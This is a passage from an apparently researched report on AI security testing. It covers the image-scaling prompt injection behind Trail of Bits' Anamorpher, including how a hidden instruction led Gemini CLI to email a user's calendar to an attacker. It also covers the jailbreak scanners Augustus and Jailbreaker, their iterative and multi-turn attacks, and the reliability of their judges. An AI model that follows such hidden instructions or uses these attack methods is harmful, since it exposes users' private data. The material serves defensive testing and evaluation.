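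A better detector slowed this attacker but did not stop it. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections when they used it to protect Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. After 64 attempts, the attacker still succeeded on 84% of tasks, compared with 94% without the detector. The detector also blocked 7% of harmless pages, and the assistant completed 91% of ordinary tasks, down from 98%.

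## Anamorpher: Trail of Bits releases a tool together with a vulnerability

Perplexity commissioned the Comet audit, but Trail of Bits also attacks products without being hired to. On 21 August 2025 the firm published a way to hide instructions in an image, along with Anamorpher, a free program that builds such images. Open Source For You, in *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher*, credits the attack to Kikimora Morozova and Suha Sabi Hussain.

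Many AI applications shrink large images before passing them to the model. An attacker can build an image that looks ordinary at full size but shows text once it is shrunk. When a user uploads the image, the model receives the smaller version and may follow the text as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, but here the user cannot see the injected text even when looking at the image they upload.

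### How shrinking reveals text

Suppose an application shrinks an image from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000. Each block of 16 pixels, four by four, has to become a single pixel, and the scaling algorithm decides how much each of the 16 counts. Trail of Bits built attacks for three common algorithms:

- **Nearest neighbour** copies one pixel from the block and ignores the other 15.
- **Bilinear** blends the four pixels closest to the sampling point.
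- **Bicubic** uses all 16 but gives them very unequal weights.

The table shows what happens to two dark blocks in which every pixel starts at a brightness of 20, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The attacker raises only the top-left pixel to 255 in the first block, and the four central pixels to 80 in the second. The results use the weights that OpenCV, a widely used image library, applies when shrinking an image by a factor of exactly four.

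| Algorithm | Corner pixel raised to 255 | Four central pixels raised to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 255 | 20 |
| Bilinear | 20 | 80 |
| Bicubic | 22 | 105 |
| Plain average of all 16 | 35 | 35 |

The plain average roughly indicates how bright the block looks without zooming in. Both blocks look about equally dark, but nearest neighbour turns the first white and bicubic turns the second mid-grey. An image built for one algorithm can fail completely under another.

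The bicubic result is brighter than any pixel in the block. Each central pixel has a weight of about 0.353, so the four together count for 1.41, and small negative weights on the pixels along the edges bring the total back to 1. The calculation for the second block is:

20 + 4 × 0.353 × (80 − 20) ≈ 105

Trail of Bits calls the pixels that contribute most to the shrunk image "high-importance" pixels. Anamorpher starts with a decoy picture that has large dark areas and uses least-squares optimization to find the pixel changes that minimize the total squared difference between the shrunk image and the one the attacker wants. In the firm's bicubic example, the background turns red after shrinking while the letters stay almost black, so the text stands out far more than at full size.

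An outsider usually doesn't know which algorithm a product uses to shrink images. The same algorithm also behaves differently across software libraries, partly because some of them smooth the image to prevent this kind of distortion. Trail of Bits therefore had to identify each product's algorithm before attacking it. The firm made test images with checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges, which blur or distort in characteristic ways when shrunk. The results were usually enough to choose the right attack.

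### Earlier work on image-scaling attacks

The technique is older than the current generation of AI products. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* described the "downscaling attack" in 2017, before the 2020 TU Braunschweig paper that Open Source For You credits with first theorising it. The 2017 paper set three conditions for success: the crafted image must shrink to the attacker's target, it must look meaningful to a person, and its meaning must differ from the target's.

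*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao et al., 2019) demonstrated this on several popular scaling algorithms. Its best-known example, described in *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021), is a picture of sheep that becomes a picture of a wolf when scaled down.

These researchers were attacking image classifiers, which often accept images of only one fixed size. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that the default settings of some common machine-learning systems were vulnerable. It also pointed out that a human moderator might approve a picture that the machine classifies as something malicious, or a person might see forbidden content in a picture that the machine has marked as harmless. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applied the method to training data, where someone inspecting the full-size pictures would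 not notice the tampering.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces all these attacks to the fact that scaling algorithms do not treat all pixels equally. It also notes that making a classifier more robust would not help, because even a perfect classifier will report a wolf if the shrunk image contains one.

Trail of Bits hid a written instruction in the image instead of a wolf. An assistant that follows the instruction may use its tools on the attacker's behalf, whereas a deceived classifier only gives a wrong label. But an assistant can also read the hidden text correctly and decline to follow it, so training the model to resist prompt injection should help, while a more accurate classifier would not have helped against the wolf. Shrinking the image is a way to hide the instruction from the user, and it doesn't make the model more likely to follow it.

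### What it took to steal a calendar

Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on six Google and third-party interfaces:

- Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for developers who work at a command line
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's web workbench for building AI applications
- Gemini's website
- Gemini's programming interface, which the testers reached through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
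- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

The firm believes that many other products are vulnerable. It published no success rates for any of the six.

It described only the theft from Gemini CLI in detail. The consultants had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that lets one program operate others, such as a calendar or an email account. Zapier's default configuration for this connection turned on a Gemini CLI option that approved every tool call automatically. When the user uploaded the image, the hidden text made the assistant take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker. Gemini CLI did not show a preview of the shrunk image or ask for confirmation.

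The theft therefore required the victim to upload an image made by the attacker, and it required an assistant that could read private data and send it out without confirmation. If Gemini CLI had asked before sending the email, the user could have noticed the unfamiliar address. Google and Zapier share responsibility, since Google's software shrank the image without showing the user the result and Zapier's default setting removed the confirmation.

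The evidence for the other products is weaker. In its September newsletter, Trail of Bits (2025) claimed to have stolen data through Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark, but its original post does not explain what data or which tools were involved. For Vertex AI Studio, the post emphasizes that the user sees the full-size picture instead of the one the model receives. This proves that an instruction can be hidden from the user, but in a chat window with no tools attached, it can do little more than produce a misleading answer.

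### What the makers knew, and when

Trail of Bits did not say in its post when it told Google or Genspark about the attack, how they responded, or whether they changed their products. It files the post under "Disclosure" in its online library but gives no timeline there either.

The firm's September newsletter reports that Signal, 1Password and Slack had patched a different flaw, but mentions no patch for image scaling. This is weak evidence that no fix was available by then, since the firm may have left it out. The firm's account does not establish whether it released Anamorpher before or after any fix.

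Another flaw in Gemini CLI has a much clearer history. The security company Tracebit found that the tool could silently run malicious code on a user's machine, and reported this to Google on 27 June 2025, two days after the tool's release. Google gave the flaw a top priority rating and fixed it on 25 July. Tracebit published its findings on the agreed date, 28 July. SC Media quoted Google as saying that its security model for Gemini CLI relied on sandboxing, which confines what a program can reach. Tracebit noted that the tool ran without a sandbox by default.

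Google has treated hidden text differently in at least one case. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that the company declined to issue a fix for an attack that put invisible characters in an email for Gemini to read, on the grounds that this was social engineering and not a security flaw. Like the invisible characters, image scaling hides an instruction from the user, but the calendar theft also depended on a setting that let the assistant act without asking.

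### The dispute over releasing the tool

The best reason for Trail of Bits to release *Anamorpher*, rather than only describe the attack, is that developers cannot test for this weakness with a standard image. They need one built for their own scaling algorithm and image size. *Anamorpher* lets them compare the effect of an image across four common software libraries and add their own algorithm. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* likewise presents it as a tool for other researchers.

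A public release also reaches companies that the firm could not have warned. If the weakness is as widespread as Trail of Bits believes, privately notifying Google and Genspark would have left most affected developers uninformed. Developers have to interpret a failed test carefully, because an image built for the wrong algorithm will fail even against a vulnerable product.

The case against release is that the program saves attackers the same work. Anamorpher automates the tailoring of images to a particular AI system. Gigarefurb's *Hackers can hide AI prompt injection attacks in resized images* plays down the danger because an attacker must do this tailoring, and adapt the method too, for a fairly small amount of personal data. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* says others could repeat this specialised attack wherever defences are lacking.

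A competent attacker could have managed without Anamorpher, because other ways to produce the attack were already public. Xiao and colleagues had published code that anyone could run, as Bentham's Gaze notes, and students at University College London reproduced the attack for a course from the mathematics in the paper, without consulting the code. A second academic project, *2019-scalingattack* on GitHub, offers both attacks and defences through a simple programming interface. Anamorpher would mainly help less skilled attackers, who would still have to identify the target's algorithm, get the image to a victim and find an assistant with useful tools.

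There is little evidence that attackers or defenders have used Anamorpher. SecurityWeek and TechRadar report no attacks outside Trail of Bits' demonstrations and no company that used the tool to find a weakness in its own product. Anamorpher ranks eighth in a list of the firm's repositories by GitHub stars, but users can star a project without running it. The firm also demonstrated the tool at Black Hat Europe 2025, in a talk that extended the idea to audio and other kinds of image processing.

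Images can still deliver injections, whether or not they are shrunk. In *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, Sood (2026) reported in July on another demonstration by researchers, which showed that a seemingly harmless picture could make AI coding assistants expose sensitive data.

### Defences

Trail of Bits recommends that applications limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If an application has to alter an image, it should show the user the exact version that the model will receive, even at a command line or through an API. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* showed that one image can turn into two completely different pictures when shrunk to two different sizes, so an ordinary thumbnail could look harmless while the model's copy contains the instruction. A preview is useless in an automated process where nobody looks at the images.

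The firm advises against relying on a safer scaling algorithm, since attacks are not limited to the three algorithms that Anamorpher covers. Academic researchers have put more effort into this approach. In the table above, a plain average removes the attacker's advantage because every pixel counts equally, and the London students found a fairly simple way to stop their attack images from working. Such a change could protect an application whose developer controls every step that resizes an image, but it would not help if another service shrank the image again later.

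Another option is to detect manipulated images. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* describes two methods that rely on the image's content changing when it is shrunk. Hiding a few lines of text in a dark corner changes much less of the picture than replacing a flock of sheep with a wolf, so it may be harder to detect this way.

Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be requiring explicit user confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call, because this works however the attacker hides the instruction. Two months earlier, Google (2025) had described a different safeguard, in which Gemini notifies users after its defences have stopped an injection. Unlike a confirmation request, such a notice depends on the defences recognising the attack.

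In its conference talk, Trail of Bits also recommended the action selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions that the developer has approved. This limits the damage to what those actions can do. The pattern would have prevented the calendar theft if the list had allowed the assistant to read appointments but not to email them to a new address.

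## Augustus and Jailbreaker: Praetorian and SpecterOps package known attacks in 2026

Anamorpher produces only image-scaling attacks. In July 2026, Praetorian added these attacks, for the same three algorithms, to Augustus, a scanner with more than 200 others. SpecterOps released Jailbreaker, a test bench for running jailbreaks and keeping the results, on 29 June 2026. Both firms took most of their attacks from published research and focused on making them easier to run. The reliability of the results depends largely on the detector or judge, and independent tests have found large errors in tools of this kind.

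### Julius: finding the server

Praetorian announced Julius, a companion to Augustus, on 30 January in *Introducing Julius* (2026). After finding an open port on a client's network, a tester uses Julius to learn whether the software behind the port serves a language model. Developers sometimes set up such servers without telling their security team. Praetorian cites a count of more than 14,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet can reach.

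Julius identifies the server software, not the model. It sends web requests to addresses that particular products use, then checks each response's status code, headers and text against a set of rules. Several rules may match because many products imitate OpenAI's interface, so Julius gives each match a specificity score from 1 to 100 and lists the most specific first. For example, the gateway program LiteLLM scores 85, and the generic label "OpenAI-compatible" scores 30. Julius can also retrieve a list of the server's models if the server offers one.

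Julius recognised about 17 products at launch and 63 by 24 March, but these counts did not measure how reliably it detected them. In *Julius* (2026), Praetorian reported that tests on live servers had exposed 14 detection bugs. One rule matched every application built with FastAPI, a common Python web framework. Five probes had header rules that never worked over HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol.

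### How Augustus runs a scan

Augustus takes over once the tester knows where the model is. A scan has five steps:

1. The tester selects probes. One probe might ask the model to adopt a persona without restrictions, and another might hide an instruction in Morse code.
2. Augustus can transform the prompts before sending them. It can encode or paraphrase them, turn them into poems, or translate them into languages that are rare in safety training. A tester can chain several transformations.
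3. A component called a generator sends each prompt to the model, either through one of the supported providers or to a web address that the tester supplies.
4. A detector scores the response by looking for a pattern or asking a judge model.
5. Augustus records the score and a verdict, which the tester can export as a table, a data file or a web page.

Some probes repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacking model writes a prompt, a judge model scores the target's answer, and the attacking model uses the score to write a better prompt. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) follows several lines of attack at once and drops the weakest. Both are published academic methods. The judge's mistakes matter more here than in a single test because the score also guides the search for new prompts. If the judge overrates one kind of harmless answer, the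 attacking model will learn to write prompts that elicit more answers of that kind.

Praetorian's *Introducing Augustus* calls the program a "Go-native reimplementation inspired by garak". Programs written in Go compile to a single file, so a consultant can run Augustus on a client's machine without installing Python. Augustus also runs different probes in parallel, whereas garak runs the prompts within one probe in parallel. Praetorian says Augustus is faster and uses less memory, but gives no measurements. A scan probably spends most of its time waiting for the model to answer, so running probes in parallel may affect speed more than the language does.

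Praetorian says the first version of Augustus included tests that compare the Go and Python implementations. Such tests can catch the kind of bug that *AdversariaLLM* found in other attack code. But any garak detector that Augustus copies faithfully will still have its original mistakes.

### What a count of probes leaves out

Praetorian advertises more than 210 probes in 47 categories for Augustus, compared with 160 or more probes for garak. It lists 28 providers with 43 connection variants for Augustus, compared with 22 providers and more than 35 variants for garak. One of its comparison tables sets Augustus's 28 providers against garak's 35 variants, which makes Augustus look smaller than it is.

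The firm's counts also disagree with one another:

| Where Praetorian gives the count | Probes | Detectors | Transformations | Providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julius announcement | 46+ "patterns" | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| First version, 6 February 2026 | 210+ | 90+ | 7 | 28 |
| Article on version 0.0.9 | 172 | 109 | 31 | 28 |
| Version 0.14.8, 23 July 2026 | 210+ | 90+ | 7 | 28 |
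| Documentation for its paid platform | 46+ | 28 | 5 | 19 |

The figure of 46 may be the number of probe families, since it is close to the 47 categories. The July figures appear out of date, since Praetorian announced 47 new probes that month but kept its headline number at "210+".

Probes differ so much in size that an exact count would not settle the matter. Augustus includes DoNotAnswer, an academic set of 941 questions. It also has 19 encodings, 20 variants of guardrail bypass, and 16 variants of FlipAttack, which reverses or reorders characters. If each encoding and variant counts as a probe, those three groups make up 55 of the 210. A model that detects attacks in reversed text may resist all 16 FlipAttack variants for the same reason, much as related wrappers in Spikee's dataset could fail together.

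Coverage also depends on what the client's application can do. Even with hundreds of jailbreaks available, a tester has to write a separate probe to find out whether a shop's chatbot shows one customer another customer's orders.

The detector count has similar problems. Version 0.14.8 contains what Praetorian labels placeholder detectors for one type of image attack, as well as detectors that always return the same score. A constant score helps check that the software runs, but does not distinguish a successful attack from a failed one.

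Praetorian's launch article cites other people's results rather than any from running Augustus. It reports that FlipAttack beat GPT-4o's defences 98% of the time, that DeepSeek R1 failed against all 50 prompts in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, and that 86% of 36 applications in another study were vulnerable to prompt injection. The sample output for Augustus also seems to be an illustration, since the February and July instructions list different probes but show the same three scores, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05.

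### Conversations and tool servers

On 20 March, Praetorian's *Augustus v0.0.9* (2026) announced attacks that unfold over a whole conversation. An attacking model talks to the target, and a judge scores progress after every turn. Two of the four strategies, Crescendo and GOAT, come from published papers and also appear in Spikee. In a third, Mischievous User, the attacking model plays a curious customer who gradually drifts towards a forbidden subject. Praetorian credits this idea partly to promptfoo.

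The remaining strategy, Hydra, deletes the exchange from the conversation whenever the target refuses, then tries a different approach. This works only if the tester controls the conversation history, as when calling a model directly. Many chatbots keep the history on their own servers, and for those the tester has to switch the deletion off. Hydra is therefore better suited to testing a model than a client's finished product.

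Praetorian reported one result for each strategy, all against GPT-4o mini, a small model that NetSPI had tested in 2024. GOAT reached a perfect score in one turn and Mischievous User in four. Crescendo obtained lock-picking instructions in two turns, with a score of 0.80. Praetorian did not report how GPT-4o mini responds when asked directly how to pick a lock.

The default threshold for a successful attack also changed between versions, from 0.7 in March to 0.8 in July. An attack stops and counts as a success when the judge's score reaches the threshold, so a conversation that peaked at 0.75 would have succeeded only under the March default. Praetorian advises testers to lower the threshold when scores are high but no attack succeeds.

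Checking after every turn gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Suppose it overrates a harmless answer 5% of the time, independently at each turn. The chance that a ten-turn conversation with no real success still counts as one is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

By default, Augustus adds another judge to catch successful attacks that the main judge missed, though this could add false alarms.

The July release covered hidden text in images and PDF files, attacks on a model's reasoning, and attempts to make a model pick the wrong tool. Augustus also tests servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Some of these tests are specific to language models, such as tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions for the model that reads it. Others look for ordinary web flaws that can exist whatever model is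 connected, such as a server accepting callers without a password or reading files outside its permitted folder. Evidence of such a flaw can be much clearer than a judge's assessment of a model's written response.

Even so, Praetorian has had to correct several faults in Augustus that made targets look safer than they were:

- Four kinds of tool-server probe received valid evidence of a flaw and discarded it.
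- Probes that never reached the model, because of a failed login or a timeout, counted as passes.
- Augustus reported some tools as covered although it had sent them only malformed requests, because it could not read complicated input formats.

Praetorian documents these corrections openly, which is useful to anyone who kept an old clean report.

### Jailbreaker: keeping a record of each attempt

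SpecterOps released Jailbreaker as part of GhostWorks, a programme it had announced three weeks earlier. Its *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) presents the programme as a practical conversation about AI for defenders and red teamers. Jailbreaker's developer, Neeraj Gupta, wanted to know whether safety improvements work. A developer may add a guardrail and find that the model seems to behave better, until a slightly different prompt brings the old failure back. Gupta writes that most people still rely on intuition to decide whether a change made a measurable difference.

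Testers working manually forget which prompt produced a response, or accidentally change the target's settings between runs. Jailbreaker is a web application that stores the original request, the technique, the final prompt, the model's configuration, the response and the score together in a database. The tester chooses a target model, an attacking model for techniques that need one, and a judge.

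The tester can also run a baseline to see how the target behaves without a jailbreak. If the target answers the plain request, a jailbreak that gets the same answer has not revealed a new weakness. A baseline would have helped readers interpret Praetorian's lock-picking result and the successes of NetSPI's "Direct" technique.

For larger tests, Jailbreaker pairs every request in a dataset with every chosen technique. Ten requests and twenty techniques give 200 combinations, which SpecterOps calls cells. The program tracks each cell, breaks down the results by technique and request type, and can repeat the experiment after the developer changes something.

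Repeating an experiment is better than relying on intuition, but 200 cells are only enough to detect fairly large changes. If a new guardrail cut the attack success rate from 20% to 10%, one run before and one after would have about an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant drop. Having the same chance of detecting a cut from 20% to 15% would take about 900 cells per run. These estimates assume that cells are independent, but cells that share a technique or a request are not fully independent.

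In Techzine's *SpecterOps*, Gupta advises running each prompt several times, as does the OWASP AI Exchange. Jailbreaker can also retry failed cells. This makes sense after a lost connection, but retrying refusals too would inflate the success rate.

A developer who reruns the same prompts after every change and keeps adjusting a guardrail until all 200 cells pass may only have taught it to recognise those 200 prompts. Jailbreaker's iterative techniques, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, make this less likely because they generate new prompts each time. But the attacks before and after the change then differ, so some of the difference in results may come from the attacks rather than the guardrail.

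Testing with only unsafe requests also can't show whether a guardrail blocks too much, so *AdversariaLLM* includes datasets that measure usefulness and the refusal of harmless requests. Jailbreaker users could upload harmless requests too, but Gupta's announcement only describes datasets of unsafe ones.

Gupta mainly compares Jailbreaker with PyRIT, Microsoft's framework. Gupta calls PyRIT a strong project for people who want to assemble their own tests in Python, and offers Jailbreaker to those who would rather open an application and start. Some of Jailbreaker's transformations derive from PyRIT. SpecterOps published no results from running the tool, and the customer-support chatbot throughout the announcement is hypothetical.

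### How often detectors and judges are wrong

The most thorough independent test of such a scanner is *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), which ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models, from Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI. The researchers repeated each scan three times, collecting about 23,000 responses, and scored every response twice, once with garak's default evaluators and once with Grok 4.1 as a judge. Both scorings used the same responses, so any difference came from the scoring.

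The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the category that tests whether a model supports misleading claims, they disagreed on 97%, which looks more like the result of opposite definitions of success than random error. They disagreed on only 1.3% of responses in a category that asks the model to continue a text.

Disagreement does not translate directly into a different success rate. Let a be the share of responses that only garak's evaluator counts as successes, and b the share that only the judge counts:

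disagreement = a + b

difference in success rate = a − b

The success rate stays the same if the two kinds of disagreement are equally common, even though many individual verdicts are wrong. It changes by the full rate of disagreement if all the disagreements go one way. Erez and colleagues found that scores could vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator.

Much of the trouble seems to come from simple rules. About 82% of garak's evaluators match keywords or patterns, and the researchers show one that counted a refusal as a successful attack. When they used another model, GPT-5.2, to check the verdicts and replaced evaluators in the unstable categories, accuracy, measured as agreement with GPT-5.2, rose from 72% to 89%. The researchers also checked GPT-5.2's verdicts against human labels.

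Even 89% is too low for measuring a model that rarely fails. Suppose an evaluator is right 89% of the time for both successful and failed attacks, and the true attack success rate is 2%. By the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give, the scanner would report on average:

(0.89 × 0.02) + (0.11 × 0.98) = 12.6%

Most of the reported successes would be false alarms.

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same company, Fujitsu, used human labels from the start. It tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on four models, with more than 1,000 responses labelled by hand. Garak misjudged up to 37% of successful attacks. PyRIT, which uses language models as judges, made the fewest errors. All four tools have changed since then, but the 2026 study also found that model judges outperform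 fixed rules.

A model judge still fails when it needs information that the answer doesn't contain. *LLM as a Judge*, by Burton, Shala and Das, describes several such cases found by the security vendor Trend Micro. In one, a target model recommended a Python package that does not exist, and GPT-4, acting as the judge, did not notice. An attacker could register a malicious package under the invented name and wait for developers to install it. Trend Micro's remedy was to look up each name in the official registry, but this stops working once an attacker has registered the name. Augustus has probes for invented packages in seven programming languages, and the results of those probes depend on how well it can check the package names.

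GPT-4o also failed to recognise a leaked system prompt until the testers gave it the original for comparison. A tester using Jailbreaker would have the original, because the tool records each target's configuration.

Attacks can also affect the judge. In another of Trend Micro's tests, the target repeated a disguised attack in its answer, and the judge followed the attack instead of assessing the answer. That judge came from the same model family as the target. Jailbreaker lets a tester use one model as target, attacker and judge. Gupta suggests this setup for trying out the workflow, but it would be a poor choice for results that go to a client.

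Burton and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on more than 800 responses. They ranked one of Trend Micro's own models best for combined accuracy and cost. The company also sells an AI scanner, so the ranking deserves less weight than the individual failures. None of these studies tested Augustus or Jailbreaker. Augustus is probably closer to garak, given its origins, but it also offers several model judges, so its accuracy will vary with the detector the tester selects.

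### Using the results in a client report

| | Augustus | Jailbreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from published work | Garak's design; GCG, PAIR, TAP, Crescendo, GOAT and many single prompts | PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and other techniques; some of PyRIT's transformations |
| Added by the firm | A portable program, the link to Julius, Hydra | Baselines, experiments and records in one application |
| Evidence for a report | Scored responses; for tool-server flaws, steps to reproduce the finding by hand | The prompt, settings, response and score for each attempt, with a baseline |
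| Published results from running it | One conversation for each multi-turn strategy | None |

Augustus's tool-server findings are the easiest to defend in a report because the client's engineers can follow the steps and see the flaw. For a jailbreak, Jailbreaker's records give the client more to check than a score of 0.85 would. In either case, a consultant can remove most false alarms with little effort by reading every reported success before including it in the report.

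Missed attacks are harder to find, because they are scattered among thousands of passes that nobody reads. A consultant could check a random sample. If 100 sampled passes contain no missed attacks, the true share is probably below 3%, but that could still mean up to 150 missed attacks in a scan with 5,000 passes.

A clean scan is also little evidence that a system can resist attacks the tool doesn't include. When Praetorian had Claude work through Augustus's methodology against a client's AI agent, the automated conversations revealed useful patterns in the agent's behaviour, but the serious finding came from a route the testers devised themselves.

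## How findings from client work become public

Security consultancies normally disclose a serious flaw in a client's AI agent, like the one Praetorian's testers found, only to the client. They publish some of what they learn on engagements, but usually only after removing the client's name, the details of the system, or both. As a result, readers can rarely tell how much of a tool or benchmark came from paid work.

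### What the contract allows

A testing contract deals separately with who owns the report and who may disclose its contents. Standard terms from NCC Group (2024), NetSPI (for clients who buy through a reseller) and Cognisys (*Master Service Agreement*, 2026) differ on ownership, but all three restrict disclosure.

| Firm | Who owns the report | What the firm keeps for its own use | When the firm may disclose confidential information |
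|---|---|---|---|
| NCC Group | The firm, which licenses it to the client | Its existing material, and anything that does not relate solely to the client | With consent, when the law requires it, or in the public interest |
| NetSPI | The firm keeps its own material in the report and licenses the report to the client | Tools, methods, working papers, screenshots and "knowledge" | With written consent, or under a subpoena or court order |
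| Cognisys | The client | Its own tools, plus general know-how and techniques | As a separate non-disclosure agreement provides |

Owning a report does not entitle a firm to publish it. NCC Group owns the copyright in its reports, but it may not disclose confidential information that a client entrusts to it, and it defines confidential information to cover almost anything about the client's business. A firm could argue that a client never "entrusted" it with a flaw its own testers discovered, but the testers found the flaw using access the client gave them, and few consultancies would want to argue this with a customer.

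NCC Group also limits what clients can do with a report. They may share it with regulators, insurers and professional advisers, but they need the firm's written consent for most other uses outside their own company. Publishing a full report therefore usually requires both sides to agree. They can settle this at the start, since an engagement's statement of work overrides NCC Group's standard terms.

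The clauses on know-how matter more to anyone who wants to build a public tool. Cognisys may reuse general ideas, methods and techniques from an engagement as long as it respects the client's confidentiality. Kontex Security reserves the right to sell software substantially similar to what it delivered to a client if it leaves out the client's confidential information. Rapid7 gives its customers ownership of their results.

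In its account of a refund system that approved a doctored receipt, Kroll published the technique, the type of business and the likely financial damage, but left out the retailer's name and the text that its testers laid over the image. Deciding whether to publish an attack's exact wording is difficult, because a successful attack may mention the client's tools or repeat phrases from its system prompt.

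### Routes from an engagement to the public

The simplest way to make findings public is to get the client's permission. Trail of Bits publishes the audit reports that its "clients clear for release", and its online catalogue lists hundreds of them. Its page *Every part of the report does a job* presents this as a selling point over firms that "compete on secrecy". According to the page, every published report lists the person-weeks spent, scores each flaw for severity and difficulty, and records a retest of the client's fixes.

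The Trail of Bits account of the Comet audit contains none of those things. Even when a client agrees to publish some findings, outsiders may not get the information they need to evaluate them.

A firm can also publish an attack without the client's details. Spikee makes this easy by keeping documents, malicious instructions and jailbreak wrappers in separate files, called seeds. For the webmail demonstration, Capitella copied the seeds from Spikee's model benchmark, replaced the instructions with one for stealing a reset code, and added a suitable email. After an engagement, a consultant could delete the client's documents and instructions and keep a wrapper that worked. Capitella does not say which of the published wrappers, if any, came from clients.

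Another route is to build a mock system, such as the webmail application, and attack that. Its mailbox holds a meeting reminder, a password-reset message and a colleague's holiday notice with the attacker's instruction attached. Because no client owns any of it, Capitella could publish the server code, the emails and the result of every test.

A mock may be easier to attack than a real product. Capitella's mock puts the emails and the request for a summary into a single message, with no system message and no guardrail. Clients asked the firm to test summarization features, but Capitella does not present the demonstration as a copy of any of them. The 19 successes in 60 attempts therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the attack would work against a client's product.

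Firms can also turn client work into defensive advice. Capitella says the *LLM Application Security Canvas*, a framework of protective controls, came from work with clients who had LLM applications in production. Such advice can reflect what clients commonly lack without exposing any one client.

Aggregate figures protect clients by combining their results. Kroll reports that it carried out more than 100 assessments with generative-AI components in 2025 and frequently found prompt injection, but it does not say in what share of them. Brauchler is similarly imprecise about NCC Group's work, saying that across dozens of applications, many developers relied on guardrails.

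An exact count would help, but it would still leave a wide margin of error. If Kroll had found prompt injection in 60 of 100 assessments, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%. Readers would also need to know what counted as a finding, since making a chatbot print a canary is much less serious than making it approve a refund.

Kroll offers five unnamed case studies rather than rates. In one, an attacker could have made a health-insurance app generate a personalised brochure containing malicious code, and might have used it to steal health data. The app used the Model Context Protocol, which Kroll says left authentication to developers, a common source of errors. Such cases show how an attack can cause damage, but they cannot show what is typical because Kroll chose them.

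Finally, a firm can avoid the confidentiality problem by building on published research. NetSPI started its benchmark from 25 known jailbreak techniques, Praetorian took many of Augustus's attacks from academic papers, and Bishop Fox based Broken Hill on an existing algorithm. A competent team with no clients could have built all three, although client work may have influenced what these firms chose to include.

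### How much client work the public tools contain

There is only weak evidence that any of these tools or benchmarks contains findings from client work. Praetorian advertised its tools as "forged on real engagements", and Capitella introduced Spikee after a year of client assessments, but readers can't trace a particular attack to an engagement from this information. Praetorian and Capitella's firm also have a commercial reason to stress their experience.

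Confidentiality makes it almost impossible to check claims that an attack came from client work, because a consultant who properly removes a client's details from an attack also removes the evidence of where it came from. Earlier publications can show that a firm did not need a client to find a wrapper, as with the DAN persona, which was already public. But a wrapper that appears nowhere else may have come from a client or from the firm's own experiments.

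The Comet audit has the best evidence of the group because a named employee of the client vouched for the testers' work. However, its findings appeared in an article and have no documented link to any benchmark.

Client work has more plausibly influenced the tools in general ways. For example, Spikee's Burp Suite export and offline judging suit client engagements, and a team that only tested models in its own lab might never have thought of them.

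Firms could provide better evidence without naming anyone. They could label each attack as published, invented in-house or adapted from an engagement, and let an independent reviewer check a sample. NCC Group's terms allow the firm to share confidential information with certifying bodies where necessary, under a duty of confidentiality. A reviewer's confirmation would still depend on the firm's records, but it would be much stronger evidence than a line in an announcement.

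### Who buys tests and who agrees to publish

Even complete and honest figures from client work would describe only the companies that buy tests. These companies may be more careful than average, in which case the figures would understate how common flaws are elsewhere. They may also buy tests because their products handle money or medical data. Such products may have more connections for an attacker to exploit, which would make flaws look more common than they are elsewhere. Nobody outside the consultancies has the data to say which effect is larger.

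Client consent also limits which findings become public. Most reports in Trail of Bits' catalogue concern blockchain systems or cryptography, and only two are labelled "AI/ML Reviews". Some reports under broader labels may also involve AI, but the imbalance is striking for a firm that sells AI security testing. Blockchain companies may gain more from publishing because their customers want proof that somebody has checked the code before they trust it with money.

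A small difference in willingness to publish can distort the record badly. Suppose that half of 100 audits find a serious flaw, and that 10% of those clients agree to publish, compared with 40% of the others. The public would see five audits with a serious flaw and 20 without:

5 / (5 + 20) = 20%

The true share in this invented example is 50%. The bias can also go the other way, since a consultancy has little reason to write about an AI product that resisted every attack. Trail of Bits' account of Comet describes only exploits that worked.

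Findings that apply to many systems are the easiest to publish. An image link that leaks data is useful to any tester, so it fits well in a public tool. Other findings depend on how one business operates. Kroll tested a telephone agent that confirmed callers' identities by asking about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. If an injection made the agent reveal those transactions, an attacker might be able to answer the questions and take over the account. Kroll describes this as a risk and does not report that its testers did it.

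It is dangerous to give one agent both the answers needed to reset a password and the power to reset it, and a general scanner doesn't test for that combination. Public benchmarks therefore probably contain too many attacks that work across systems and too few of the business-specific flaws that could harm a client most.

### Deadlines depend on who gave permission

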